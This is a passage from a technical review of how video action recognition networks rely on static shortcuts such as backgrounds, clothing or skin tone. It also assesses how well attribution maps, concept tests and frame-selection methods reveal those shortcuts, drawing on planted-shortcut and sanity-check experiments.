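Kobayashi and colleagues trained their main network to produce features independent of those from a second, still-cue network, which received shuffled or repeated frames. They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which roughly measures whether clips with similar features in one network also tend to have similar features in the other. HSIC is zero when the two sets of features are independent. Training adjusts the main network to lower HSIC and the still-cue network to raise it, so the still-cue network keeps moving toward whatever the two have in common.

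Lower dependence between the main network and the still-cue network, as measured by HSIC, did not always mean lower bias. Among the variants tested on 32 Kinetics actions, the one with the lowest HSIC kept 74% of its accuracy when the person was missing, while another with more than twice the HSIC kept only 67%. The still-cue network may have missed some of the cues that the main network used, in which case making the two networks independent would not remove those cues.

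The method helped most with actions that depend on movement. Kobayashi and colleagues selected 13 UCF101 actions that people find hard to recognise without several frames, and 13 that people recognise easily even with the frames out of order. After a background swap, accuracy on the person's action rose from 23.6% to 33.6% in the first group but only from 11.7% to 11.9% in the second. Two actions, front crawl and the basketball dunk, are in both groups.

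These tests remove or replace either the whole person or the whole background, so a network that recognised people by their clothes would do well. The method should work against such cues, because repeated frames contain clothing and pose, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this.

### Still cues in video language models

Repeated frames can also help researchers find cues that nobody suspected. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025), in *TRoVe*, describe an automatic search in models that connect video with text. It groups similar frames from a labelled dataset, such as frames that show trees, and calculates two numbers for each group and action:

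- the model's accuracy on clips of the action without such frames, minus its accuracy on clips with them;
- the model's average confidence in its wrong answer when it receives one of these frames repeatedly, with no movement.

A high total suggests that the cue causes errors and that the model responds to it even in a still picture. On Kinetics-400, the search found between 36 and 116 such cues for each of six video models.

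One of the cues was the presence of a baby. VideoCLIP-XL was 15.4 points less accurate on "sticking tongue out" when a baby was in the clip, and its wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby". Some of these answers may have been true of the clip, since someone can carry a baby who is sticking its tongue out. Varma and colleagues also compared different clips rather than replacing the baby with an adult, so the clips with babies may have been harder for other reasons.

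### Changing the person and keeping the movement

The tests with frozen people could miss a network that has learned to ignore people who stand still and to classify the actions of moving people by their clothes. Such a network would fail on SCUFO clips, as intended, and could do well on SCUBA, where the clothes still suit the action. It could even classify the conflicting clips correctly by using only the moving person's clothes. Ruling this out requires a clip that keeps the movement but changes the person's appearance.

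Animation makes this possible. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, applied recorded human movements to 3D figures and changed only the figure's skin tone. They used 20 actions from Kinetics-400, ten movements for each and seven skin tones, with the clothes, camera and background fixed. For each pair of skin tones, they measured:

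divergence rate = number of movements with different predictions ÷ number of movements

In one example, a network predicted "cartwheeling" for a figure with lighter skin and "capoeira" for one with darker skin. All three networks in the final comparison sometimes changed their predictions when the skin tone changed. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of them on the animations, did so most often for every pair of skin tones.

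Băltărețu and colleagues then tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused more changes in prediction than others. Nearly all the significant differences disappeared after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Skin tone could still have affected the predictions, because a network that changed its answer equally often for every pair would also show no differences between pairs.

The divergence rates also don't show that skin tone has a special influence, because a network that is unsure about an animated figure may change its answer after any small alteration. Changing the colour of the figure's shirt by a similar amount would provide a baseline. An attribution map centred on a swimmer cannot rule out that the network relies on clothing, but giving the swimmer everyday clothes while keeping the stroke the same would test this.

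## Separating where a model looks from when

*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400. Two of the heat maps for the action "playing tennis" seem to support opposite conclusions about the network. One marked the moving rackets, while the other, from a different clip, marked the court but not the players.

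Two maps cannot show which of these is typical, because Grad-CAM explains one prediction at a time and the clips were chosen as illustrations. Each map is also ambiguous. Where the racket is bright, the network may have responded to its shape or its swing, and a bright court does not show that the network needed it. Saha and colleagues present the second map as a limitation of Grad-CAM, but it could equally be an accurate map of a network that relied on the background. They did not test this by removing the court to see whether the answer changed.

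### Testing still and moving concepts

Their alternative, Video-TCAV, measures how sensitive a network is to a chosen concept across many clips. It extends TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", from photographs to video. For the concept "tennis racket", it works as follows:

1. Collect clips of rackets and clips of other things.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations in one layer.
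3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction v points straight across its boundary, towards the rackets.
4. For each tennis clip, calculate whether the score for "playing tennis" would rise if the activations moved slightly in direction v.
5. Report the share of clips for which it would rise.

If the score would rise for 24 of 30 clips, the result is 0.8.

Saha and colleagues tested still and moving versions of three concepts: a person, a racket and a ball. The still version was a cropped picture repeated to make a video, and the moving version was a crop that followed the object from frame to frame. They used 30 tennis clips, 25 to 30 clips per concept and three layers of the network.

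The still concepts were hard to tell apart from a random collection of crops, especially in the early layers. The moving concepts stood out more clearly, and in the last layer the random collection had almost no influence. When the still and moving versions of one concept were compared directly, the moving version had more influence in most layers and all of the influence in the last layer. The results for the moving concepts remained significant in a test with ten other random collections.

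This is some evidence that the network does not recognise tennis from still objects alone. It does not explain the clip with the bright court, because the court was not among the concepts. The scores are also relative. Each classifier learns to separate its concept from the others in the group, so adding a court could change the score for the racket. A crop that follows a player also includes some of the court behind them.

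A moving crop also contains more static information than a repeated picture, because it shows the player in several poses. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, call this the coupling problem. A feature that seems to respond to leftward movement may respond only to an object at one position, while another feature responds to it at the next. Shuffling the frames of the moving crops would keep the poses but destroy their order, which would help show whether a feature responds to movement or to individual frames.

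Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich avoid the problem with artificial clips of a white ball on a grey background. They vary the starting position, sometimes placing the ball off the screen, so that at every moment it is equally likely to be at any point on the screen. A feature that responds only to position then has the same average activation, m, at every moment. For each clip, the test calculates how the activation varies with a property of the movement, such as speed:

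covariance = average over time of activation × (speed − average speed)

Averaged over many clips, a feature that responds only to position has zero covariance with speed, because the deviations from the average speed cancel out. A covariance reliably different from zero therefore means that the feature uses more than the current frame. The researchers found such features in three video networks (VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer) and none in DINOv2, which processes single images. But erasing these features did not consistently harm recognition of Something-Something V2 actions more than erasing static ones, so a network can represent movement without relying on it much to name an action.

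### One mask for pixels and another for frames

Vasu and colleagues return to single clips, but ask separately which pixels and which frames a network needs. Most of their tests use networks that name a noun and a verb, so that "put-down plate" consists of "plate" and "put-down". For each clip of eight frames, their method learns a pixel mask and a frame mask while the network stays fixed. It repeats these steps 500 times:

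1. Blur the pixels that the pixel mask drops.
2. Replace each frame that the frame mask drops with a copy of the nearest kept frame.
3. Give the altered clip to the network, then adjust both masks to keep "plate" and "put-down" probable while using few pixels and frames.

Suppose the frame mask keeps frame 3, with the plate in the air, and frame 6, with the plate on the counter. The network then receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, so a single jump replaces the smooth movement. If frame 6 alone were enough to predict "put-down" for this clip, all eight input frames would be identical, and the network would not need any movement.

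The method penalises masks only when they exceed a set size. It also penalises the pixel mask for marking anything in a dropped frame, which the network never receives. In a clip that one network labelled "pour water", the frame mask kept two frames in which a hand operates a tap above a pot. The pixel mask marked the tap, the pot and the hand.

Vasu and colleagues evaluate each mask with two fidelity measures:

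- F+ is the share of clips for which the network keeps its original answer when it receives only what the mask keeps.
- F− is the share for which the answer changes when the network receives only what the mask drops.

Higher is better for both. The comparison methods, Extremal Perturbation and STEP, each learn one mask over space and time. Vasu and colleagues added a frame mask to each. The table shows the results for frames with TSM. EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-Kitchens-55 are sets of kitchen videos filmed from the point of view of the person doing the action.

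| Dataset | Method | Frames kept | F+ | F− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Extremal Perturbation with frame mask | 61.6% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| | STEP with frame mask | 81.8% | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| | Separate masks | 37.9% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Extremal Perturbation with frame mask | 61.5% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | STEP with frame mask | 89.8% | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| | Separate masks | 24.5% | 0.98 | 0.62 |
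| Something-Something V2 | Extremal Perturbation with frame mask | 64.4% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| | STEP with frame mask | 86.7% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| | Separate masks | 22.1% | 0.13 | 0.62 |

On the kitchen videos, the new method kept the fewest frames and had the best scores. Its pixel masks did less well on F−, scoring 0.44 on EPIC-Kitchens-55 against 0.87 for STEP with a frame mask. However, STEP kept 70% of the pixels and the new method only 10%, so removing the pixels STEP chose left much less of the picture. Vasu and colleagues conclude that their method has the highest F− for both pixels and frames, but their results support this only for frames. Even for frames, it trailed both comparison methods on Something-Something V2 with TimeSformer instead of TSM.

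The weakest result is the F+ of 0.13 on Something-Something V2. The mask kept fewer than two of the eight frames on average, and the network's prediction from those frames alone matched its original one in only 13% of clips. Removing those frames changed the prediction in 62% of clips, so they mattered but were rarely enough on their own. This is plausible because many actions in the dataset depend on the order of events.

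The labels in this dataset do not split into a noun and a verb, so Vasu and colleagues steer the frame mask towards frames with high optical flow. In a separate test on 50 clips, this steering raised F+ from 0.175 to 0.465, but it also raised the share of frames kept from 38% to 67%. The mask therefore depends partly on which frames contain movement, whether or not the network uses that movement.

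The high F− scores for frames may be a side effect of blurring. The method penalises marked pixels in dropped frames, so the pixel mask tends to blur those frames almost entirely. Vasu and colleagues' deletion test for frames starts from the blurred clip. Once the test removes the chosen frames, the network has little but blurred pictures left, and its confidence would fall whether or not the timing mattered. Consistent with this, the area under the deletion curve for frames fell from 0.48 to 0.08 when the researchers added the penalty in a step-by-step comparison. F− has the same weakness if they computed it from the same blurred clips. Repeating the test with the dropped frames left sharp would show whether blurring explains the scores.

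### How separate the masks are

The noun is supposed to shape the pixel mask and the verb the frame mask. Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly each answer influenced each mask at the end of the optimisation on 200 clips. If the two were fully separate, the verb would have no influence on the pixel mask and the noun would have none on the frame mask. In the median clip, the verb's influence on the pixel mask was 0.85 times the noun's, and the noun's influence on the frame mask was 1.23 times the verb's, so the noun usually affected the frame mask more than the verb did.

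Even perfectly independent masks would not separate appearance from movement. Blurring a hand hides its movement as well as its shape. Dropping a frame may remove the only clear view of the plate, so a frame can matter because of what it shows clearly as well as because something moves in it.

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) builds the separation into the classifier instead. Its system, DANCE, uses features from a fixed video network to score three kinds of concept: objects, scenes and sequences of body poses. It then predicts the action from a weighted sum of these scores, so a user can see how much each concept contributed.

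A concept score may respond to something other than what its name describes. DANCE computes the pose scores from features that also contain information about the background. If a certain way of swinging a bat nearly always appears on a baseball field in the training clips, the model can learn to base the score for that swing on the field. Changing the background and checking whether the swing score stays the same would test this. DANCE also explains its own predictions, which may differ from those of a network without the concept scores.

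### Scoring each frame

Early work on the timing of evidence measured how much each frame contributes to a class score. *Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. A frame's share is the average change in the score when that frame is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the frames could be added.

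Suppose the score is 0.1 with no frames, 0.3 with only the first frame, 0.5 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first frame adds 0.2 on its own and 0.4 when the second is already present, so its share is the average, 0.3. The second adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when the first is already present, so its share is 0.5. The shares sum to 0.8, the full increase from no frames to both.

Price and Damen applied this to networks that can process sequences of different lengths, so they could remove frames without putting artificial ones in their place. On Something-Something V2, about four of every eight frames lowered the score for the correct action in TRN, a network that compares frames with one another. Removing six of the eight did not reduce TRN's accuracy. However, the researchers ranked the frames using the correct answer, so they were dropping frames that they already knew favoured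 other actions. The result does not show that TRN would be as accurate with any two frames.

The shares also differed from Grad-CAM scores averaged within each frame. The correlation between the two methods was 0.56 for TRN and 0.89 for TSN, which combines its frames more simply. In one clip of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley method gave high scores to the open door at the start and to the moment just after it closed, while Grad-CAM favoured only the open door.

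### Sets of frames that are enough

Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same thing, which makes separate scores hard to interpret. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, looks for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction on their own. A set is sufficient if:

(probability with all frames − probability with the set) ÷ probability with all frames ≤ 0.1

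If the network gives its answer a probability of 0.8 for the whole clip, a sufficient set of frames must give that answer at least 0.72. The search removes frames one at a time, each time choosing the frame whose removal leaves the highest probability. It then restores frames in reverse order until the set is sufficient, removes that set, and looks for another among the remaining frames. It fills each gap with a copy of the last kept frame before the gap, or of the next kept frame if there is no earlier one.

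For MC3-18, a convolutional network, the sets on UCF101 contained an average of 1.1 of the 16 frames. The network's accuracy was 84% with those frames and 85% with whole clips. When a set has only one frame, copies of it fill the clip, so the network usually gave the same answer for a motionless clip as for the original. However, the search picks a favourable frame, and the fact that one frame is sufficient does not prove that the network ignored movement in the full clip.

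On Something-Something V2, TimeSformer needed an average of 2.8 of its eight frames. (Wijayasingha also reports results for R3D-18 on UCF101 and V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2, but the set sizes are identical at every threshold, so at least one row is probably an error.)

The sets helped explain some mistakes. MC3-18 recognised only 20% of clips of people walking on their hands, and it labelled nearly 30% of the others "handstand pushups". The single frames that were enough for "handstand pushups" showed people upside down with their arms bent to different degrees. Frames of people walking on their hands looked much the same, so the pose visible in a still frame misled the model.

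In another clip, someone pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it back. V-JEPA 2 answered "stuffing something into something". Wijayasingha searched for a set of frames that supported the correct answer and found one that included the moment the object came back out. Keeping only those frames raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.09 to 0.91. The model could use this evidence, but other frames outweighed it when the input was the whole clip.

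### One map for places and moments

Trędowicz and colleagues developed READ for VideoMamba. It produces a single map over space and time. Averaging the map within each frame, with a correction for the frame's position, gives a score for that frame. In a correctly classified "playing tennis" clip, READ marked the racket and the striking arm during the swing and left most of the empty court unmarked. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, marked scattered pieces of the background in the same clip. As with Bargal and colleagues' two maps of a surfing clip, whether an observer suspects background bias could depend only on the choice of method.

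The timing shown in a map can also be an artifact of the attribution method, because VideoMamba's order of processing can inflate the first frame's score. Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the first of 16 frames scored highest in 300 Kinetics clips. It did in 86.7% with Layer-CAM, 67.0% with MambaLRP (a version of LRP for Mamba networks) and 28.0% with READ, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. Someone who trusted the Layer-CAM scores might conclude that the network usually decides from the opening frame.

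READ reduces this bias but does not remove it. On clips of pure noise, its scores for the Kinetics network still tended to fall from early frames to late ones (correlation −0.29), though less than those of MambaLRP (−0.51). The researchers measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. By this measure, READ ranked frames on Kinetics about as well as MambaLRP (0.144 against 0.139) but was worse at ranking places within frames (0.433 against 0.536).

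### A model that needs only one frame

Two hypothetical networks classify an eight-frame tennis clip in which the court is always visible. The first gives "playing tennis" a score of 0.9 if it receives at least one frame, because it recognises the court, and 0.1 if it receives none. The second needs all eight frames to follow the stroke and gives a score of 0.1 if any are missing.

| Method | One frame is enough | All eight are needed |
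|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores | 0.1 for each frame | 0.1 for each frame |
| Sufficient sets | Eight sets of one frame | One set of eight frames |
| Separate frame mask | One frame | As many frames as the size penalty allows |

The Shapley scores are identical because both networks treat all frames alike, so the total of 0.8 is divided equally. An even profile can therefore come from a network that follows the whole action or from one that needs to see the court in only one frame. The difference appears only when the contributions are broken down by how many frames were already present. The network that needs one frame gains the full 0.8 from the first frame added, while the network that follows the whole action gains it from the last. Price and Damen broke down contributions this way for TRN and found that the average contribution shrank as more frames were present.

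The frame mask would correctly show that the first network needs only one frame, but which of the eight it selected would be almost arbitrary. The mask would also score badly on F−, because the seven dropped frames still show the court if they stay sharp. F− would count this as a failure of the explanation, even though one frame is enough.

READ's scores depend on the network's internal calculations, so they can't be worked out from these inputs and outputs alone. Every frame that shows the court could add to the network's state and receive a share of the score, much as with the Shapley scores. Video-TCAV could miss the first network's shortcut if it tested only people, rackets and balls. If it also tested the court as a concept, a still version should have about as much influence as a moving one.

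Vasu and colleagues found a possible real case among kitchen clips that their network labelled "wash". The frame mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the network was about 90% confident in the verb. They suspect that the network recognised the sink or the running water. There were only five such clips, and an average below one means that the mask kept no frames in at least one of them. The researchers propose repeating the most informative frame throughout the clip to see whether the network stays confident, but did not run this test.

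Shuffling the frames tests only whether a model depends on their order. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues found that shuffling kitchen clips had little effect on their network's performance and sometimes improved it. They suggest that the network relied on static context. A network that ignores order may still need several frames, for instance one that shows the knife and another that shows the onion.

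## Tests of attribution maps on planted shortcuts

Someone inspecting a trained model usually doesn't know which shortcuts it uses, so they can't tell whether its attribution maps fail to show one. Researchers can test the maps by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the maps reveal it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to shortcuts the viewer had no reason to suspect.

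They used X-rays of children's hands, which a model sorts into five stages of development, X-rays of knees, which it grades for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they altered the training pictures of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty, in one of three ways:

- adding a hospital tag;
- adding a pair of vertical stripes;
- blurring the background, which they count as an artefact that a viewer can't see.

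To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. The model's "spurious score" was the fraction of these pictures that it then moved to the altered class. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class. Because they had tested the models by intervention, the researchers knew what each one used before they looked at any maps.

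### Missed shortcuts

The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture), integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network). Adebayo and colleagues scored each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the artefact, with 1 meaning identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

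| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Hands, model uses blur | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

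The maps marked the tag fairly well when the model used it, but they mostly missed the blur. Part of that difference may come from the measure, because the ideal map for the blur presumably covers the whole background, which is harder to match than a small tag.

A viewer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at pictures without it. On such pictures, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal hand models was 0.37 for gradient maps and 0.75 for Guided Backprop maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no warning of the tag. The Guided Backprop figure supports this, but 0.37 is low by their own scale, so the gradient maps did differ. Two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and comparing them would show whether the difference comes from the tag.

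The other two kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the shortcuts with TCAV, the concept test that Saha and colleagues extended to video, it exposed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the spurious and normal models looked alike. The third kind ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a test picture with a tag, tagged pictures filled the top of the ranking, but someone would have to choose a tagged test picture and notice the pattern.

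Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
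|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. People given SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, so the maps helped a little, but a median rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the spurious one.

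### False alarms

The maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. For the dog pictures, gradient maps matched the ideal map for a tag slightly better when the model did not use the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). A viewer who saw the tag highlighted could easily and wrongly conclude that the model used a shortcut.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured this more directly by training networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful cue. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

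The first group of networks used the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test data.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. All five attribution methods, including two forms of LRP, gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance across the three groups of networks. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps gave the watermark even more importance for networks trained without any watermarks.

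Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to conspicuous features, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the copyright tag on the horse pictures. The evidence in that case is stronger than a bright patch on a map, because removing the tag changed the classifier's answer. The method also doesn't mark every conspicuous tag, since the neural network's map for a tagged picture left the tag mostly unmarked.

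The measure may also miss some of what the maps contain, because it uses the absolute value of each score, which discards whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. A network that had learned "watermark means dog" might give the watermark a consistent sign, while a network trained on balanced data might not. Measuring the sign separately for cats and dogs would test this.

### Sanity checks

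An earlier experiment helps to explain the false alarms. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can't explain what a network has learned if it stays the same once the learning is gone. They ran two checks:

1. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after.
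2. They trained a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradients, SmoothGrad | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |

Guided Backprop maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to add detail, failed in the same way. In maps from the two methods with mixed results, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake the map of a partly random network for a real explanation.

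Grad-CAM passed, but on one of the four similarity measures, its maps for a network trained on ImageNet stayed about as similar as those of the methods that failed.

Attribution maps can resemble the input picture because of how they are computed. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so a black pixel stored as 0 scores 0 whatever the network has learned. Integrated gradients and one form of LRP approximate the same product. This would explain another of Clark and colleagues' results. When they stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones, the picture stayed the same, but that form of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

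Convolution adds a second cause. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is uniform in flat regions and changes at edges, so the gradient map resembles an edge drawing even when the weights are random. A hospital tag has sharp edges, which may be why Guided Backprop had both the highest detection scores for tags and some of the highest false alarm scores.

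Later work has confirmed part of this ranking and questioned the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the pictures and the task. It used pictures built with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these pictures because it marked the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, an edge drawing and a correct map may look alike, so the original check can be too harsh.

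Passing both checks is also weak evidence that an attribution method is reliable. Plain gradients passed both in 2018, yet in the 2022 tests they missed the blur and marked tags the model did not use.

### Information that people overlook

A map could contain signs of a shortcut that people miss. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not.

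The classifier received explanations from 70 networks of each kind and learned to tell which kind had produced them. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations that the remaining 60 networks produced for new pictures. Guessing would score 50%.

| Artefact | dSprites, maps | dSprites, influential pictures | dSprites, concepts | 3dshapes, maps | 3dshapes, influential pictures | 3dshapes, concepts |
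|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The maps, made with integrated gradients, carried information about the shortcut even when the artefact was absent. On artefact-free 3dshapes pictures from unaffected classes, the classifier was still right at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues note that people see nothing obvious in such maps.

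They also criticise the similarity measure behind the earlier results. In a test with artificial maps, a perfect map of the artefact scored 1.000 for detection and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score alone may mean little. Their classifier separated the two clearly, with 82.3% accuracy on the perfect maps and 51.2% on the noise.

Their results only partly answer the original question, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled explanations of networks with the same artefact. A person checking a single suspicious model for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The two groups of networks also had different training data, so the classifier may have recognised general traces of that difference. Training it on networks that use a square and testing it on networks that use a stripe would show whether it can detect shortcuts in general.

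More recent experiments vary how useful the shortcut is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes maps that show which pixels in the training pictures influenced a prediction. As a planted patch became more common in training, networks more often mistook patched ships for dogs, and a growing share of the maps' brightest pixels fell inside the patch, whose location the researchers knew.

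*Hide and Seek* (2026) instead measures how much importance an explanation gives to genuine concepts in the picture. This importance fell along with the model's accuracy on pictures without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Such a fall could be a sign of a shortcut that nobody has named, but only if there is a sounder model to compare with.

### Finding and fixing shortcuts with little data

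Looking at many maps together may reveal a cue that isn't obvious in any single map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines maps with outlines of the objects in each picture, and exposes a shortcut that barely affects accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models.

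SpRAy, the grouping method that exposed the copyright tag, is the best-known of this type. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested it under difficult conditions, along with five methods for correcting a model:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, where a group is a combination of class and cue.
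- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups that have the highest error.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher checks them, and those whose true class has not changed go into the training set with the correct label.

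Delzer and Bender used five datasets, four of them in two versions. Most versions had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, with eight and two pictures respectively in the smallest groups. The cue matched the class in 98% of pictures in the "symmetric" versions and was reliable for only one of the two classes in the "asymmetric" versions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups for six of the nine versions. The first four are symmetric, and every method except CFKD received the true group labels.

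| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
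| Tumour tissue, asymmetric version | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The uncorrected network for the first task had 97.5% accuracy on validation data with the same correlation but was close to chance on balanced test data. CFKD performed best in six of the nine versions but did not help in one. P-ClArC improved the average in all nine, though usually by less than CFKD.

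The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that a small, biased dataset lacks. DFR normally uses separate data for retraining, but here it had to reuse training pictures that the network had often memorised. Bender also helped to invent CFKD. CFKD works by changing pictures and observing the network's output, so its success supports interventions more than attribution maps.

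SpRAy, which does rely on attribution maps, was much less dependable. It recovered the groups almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness, but gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. When the cue was a watermark, it assigned 30 pictures of people who weren't smiling to the bold-watermark group, but only six belonged there. When the cue was gender, it found no usable groups.

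Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the groups by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the result. SpRAy also revealed patterns they had not planned, such as a black bar on some tissue pictures and the background colour in portraits. These could be unsuspected shortcuts, but the researchers did not test whether the networks relied on them.

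Choosing a corrected model was also difficult because, with only two validation pictures in the smallest groups, a model could look good by chance. On the follicle pictures, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with the true groups but 68.8% with SpRAy's groups, which is worse than no correction.

### From images to video

All these tests used still images. Video networks also use convolution and gradients, so they share some of the causes of false alarms. The edge filter's strong results in Hartley and colleagues' faithfulness tests on video suggest this. A racket or court line may therefore appear bright in an attribution map because of its sharp edges, but how often this happens in action recognition can only be inferred.

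Unsuspected cues are probably hard to spot in video too, though some will be harder than others. If a map highlights a tennis court, anyone can guess that the model is using the court. A difference in video compression between two sources would be more like the background blur, because viewers may not notice it even when the map highlights the right place.

The image tests do not cover cues in time, such as camera shake or the moment at which a clip begins. Researchers often use Grad-CAM on action networks, and it passed the 2018 checks, but neither Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 tests nor Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment included it.

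The same design would work for video. Researchers could add slight camera shake to the training clips of one action, then add it to clips of other actions to confirm that the network relies on it. To test for false alarms, they would train a second network with the same shake spread evenly over all actions. Viewers who didn't know about the shake would then try to tell from the two networks' maps which one had the shortcut.
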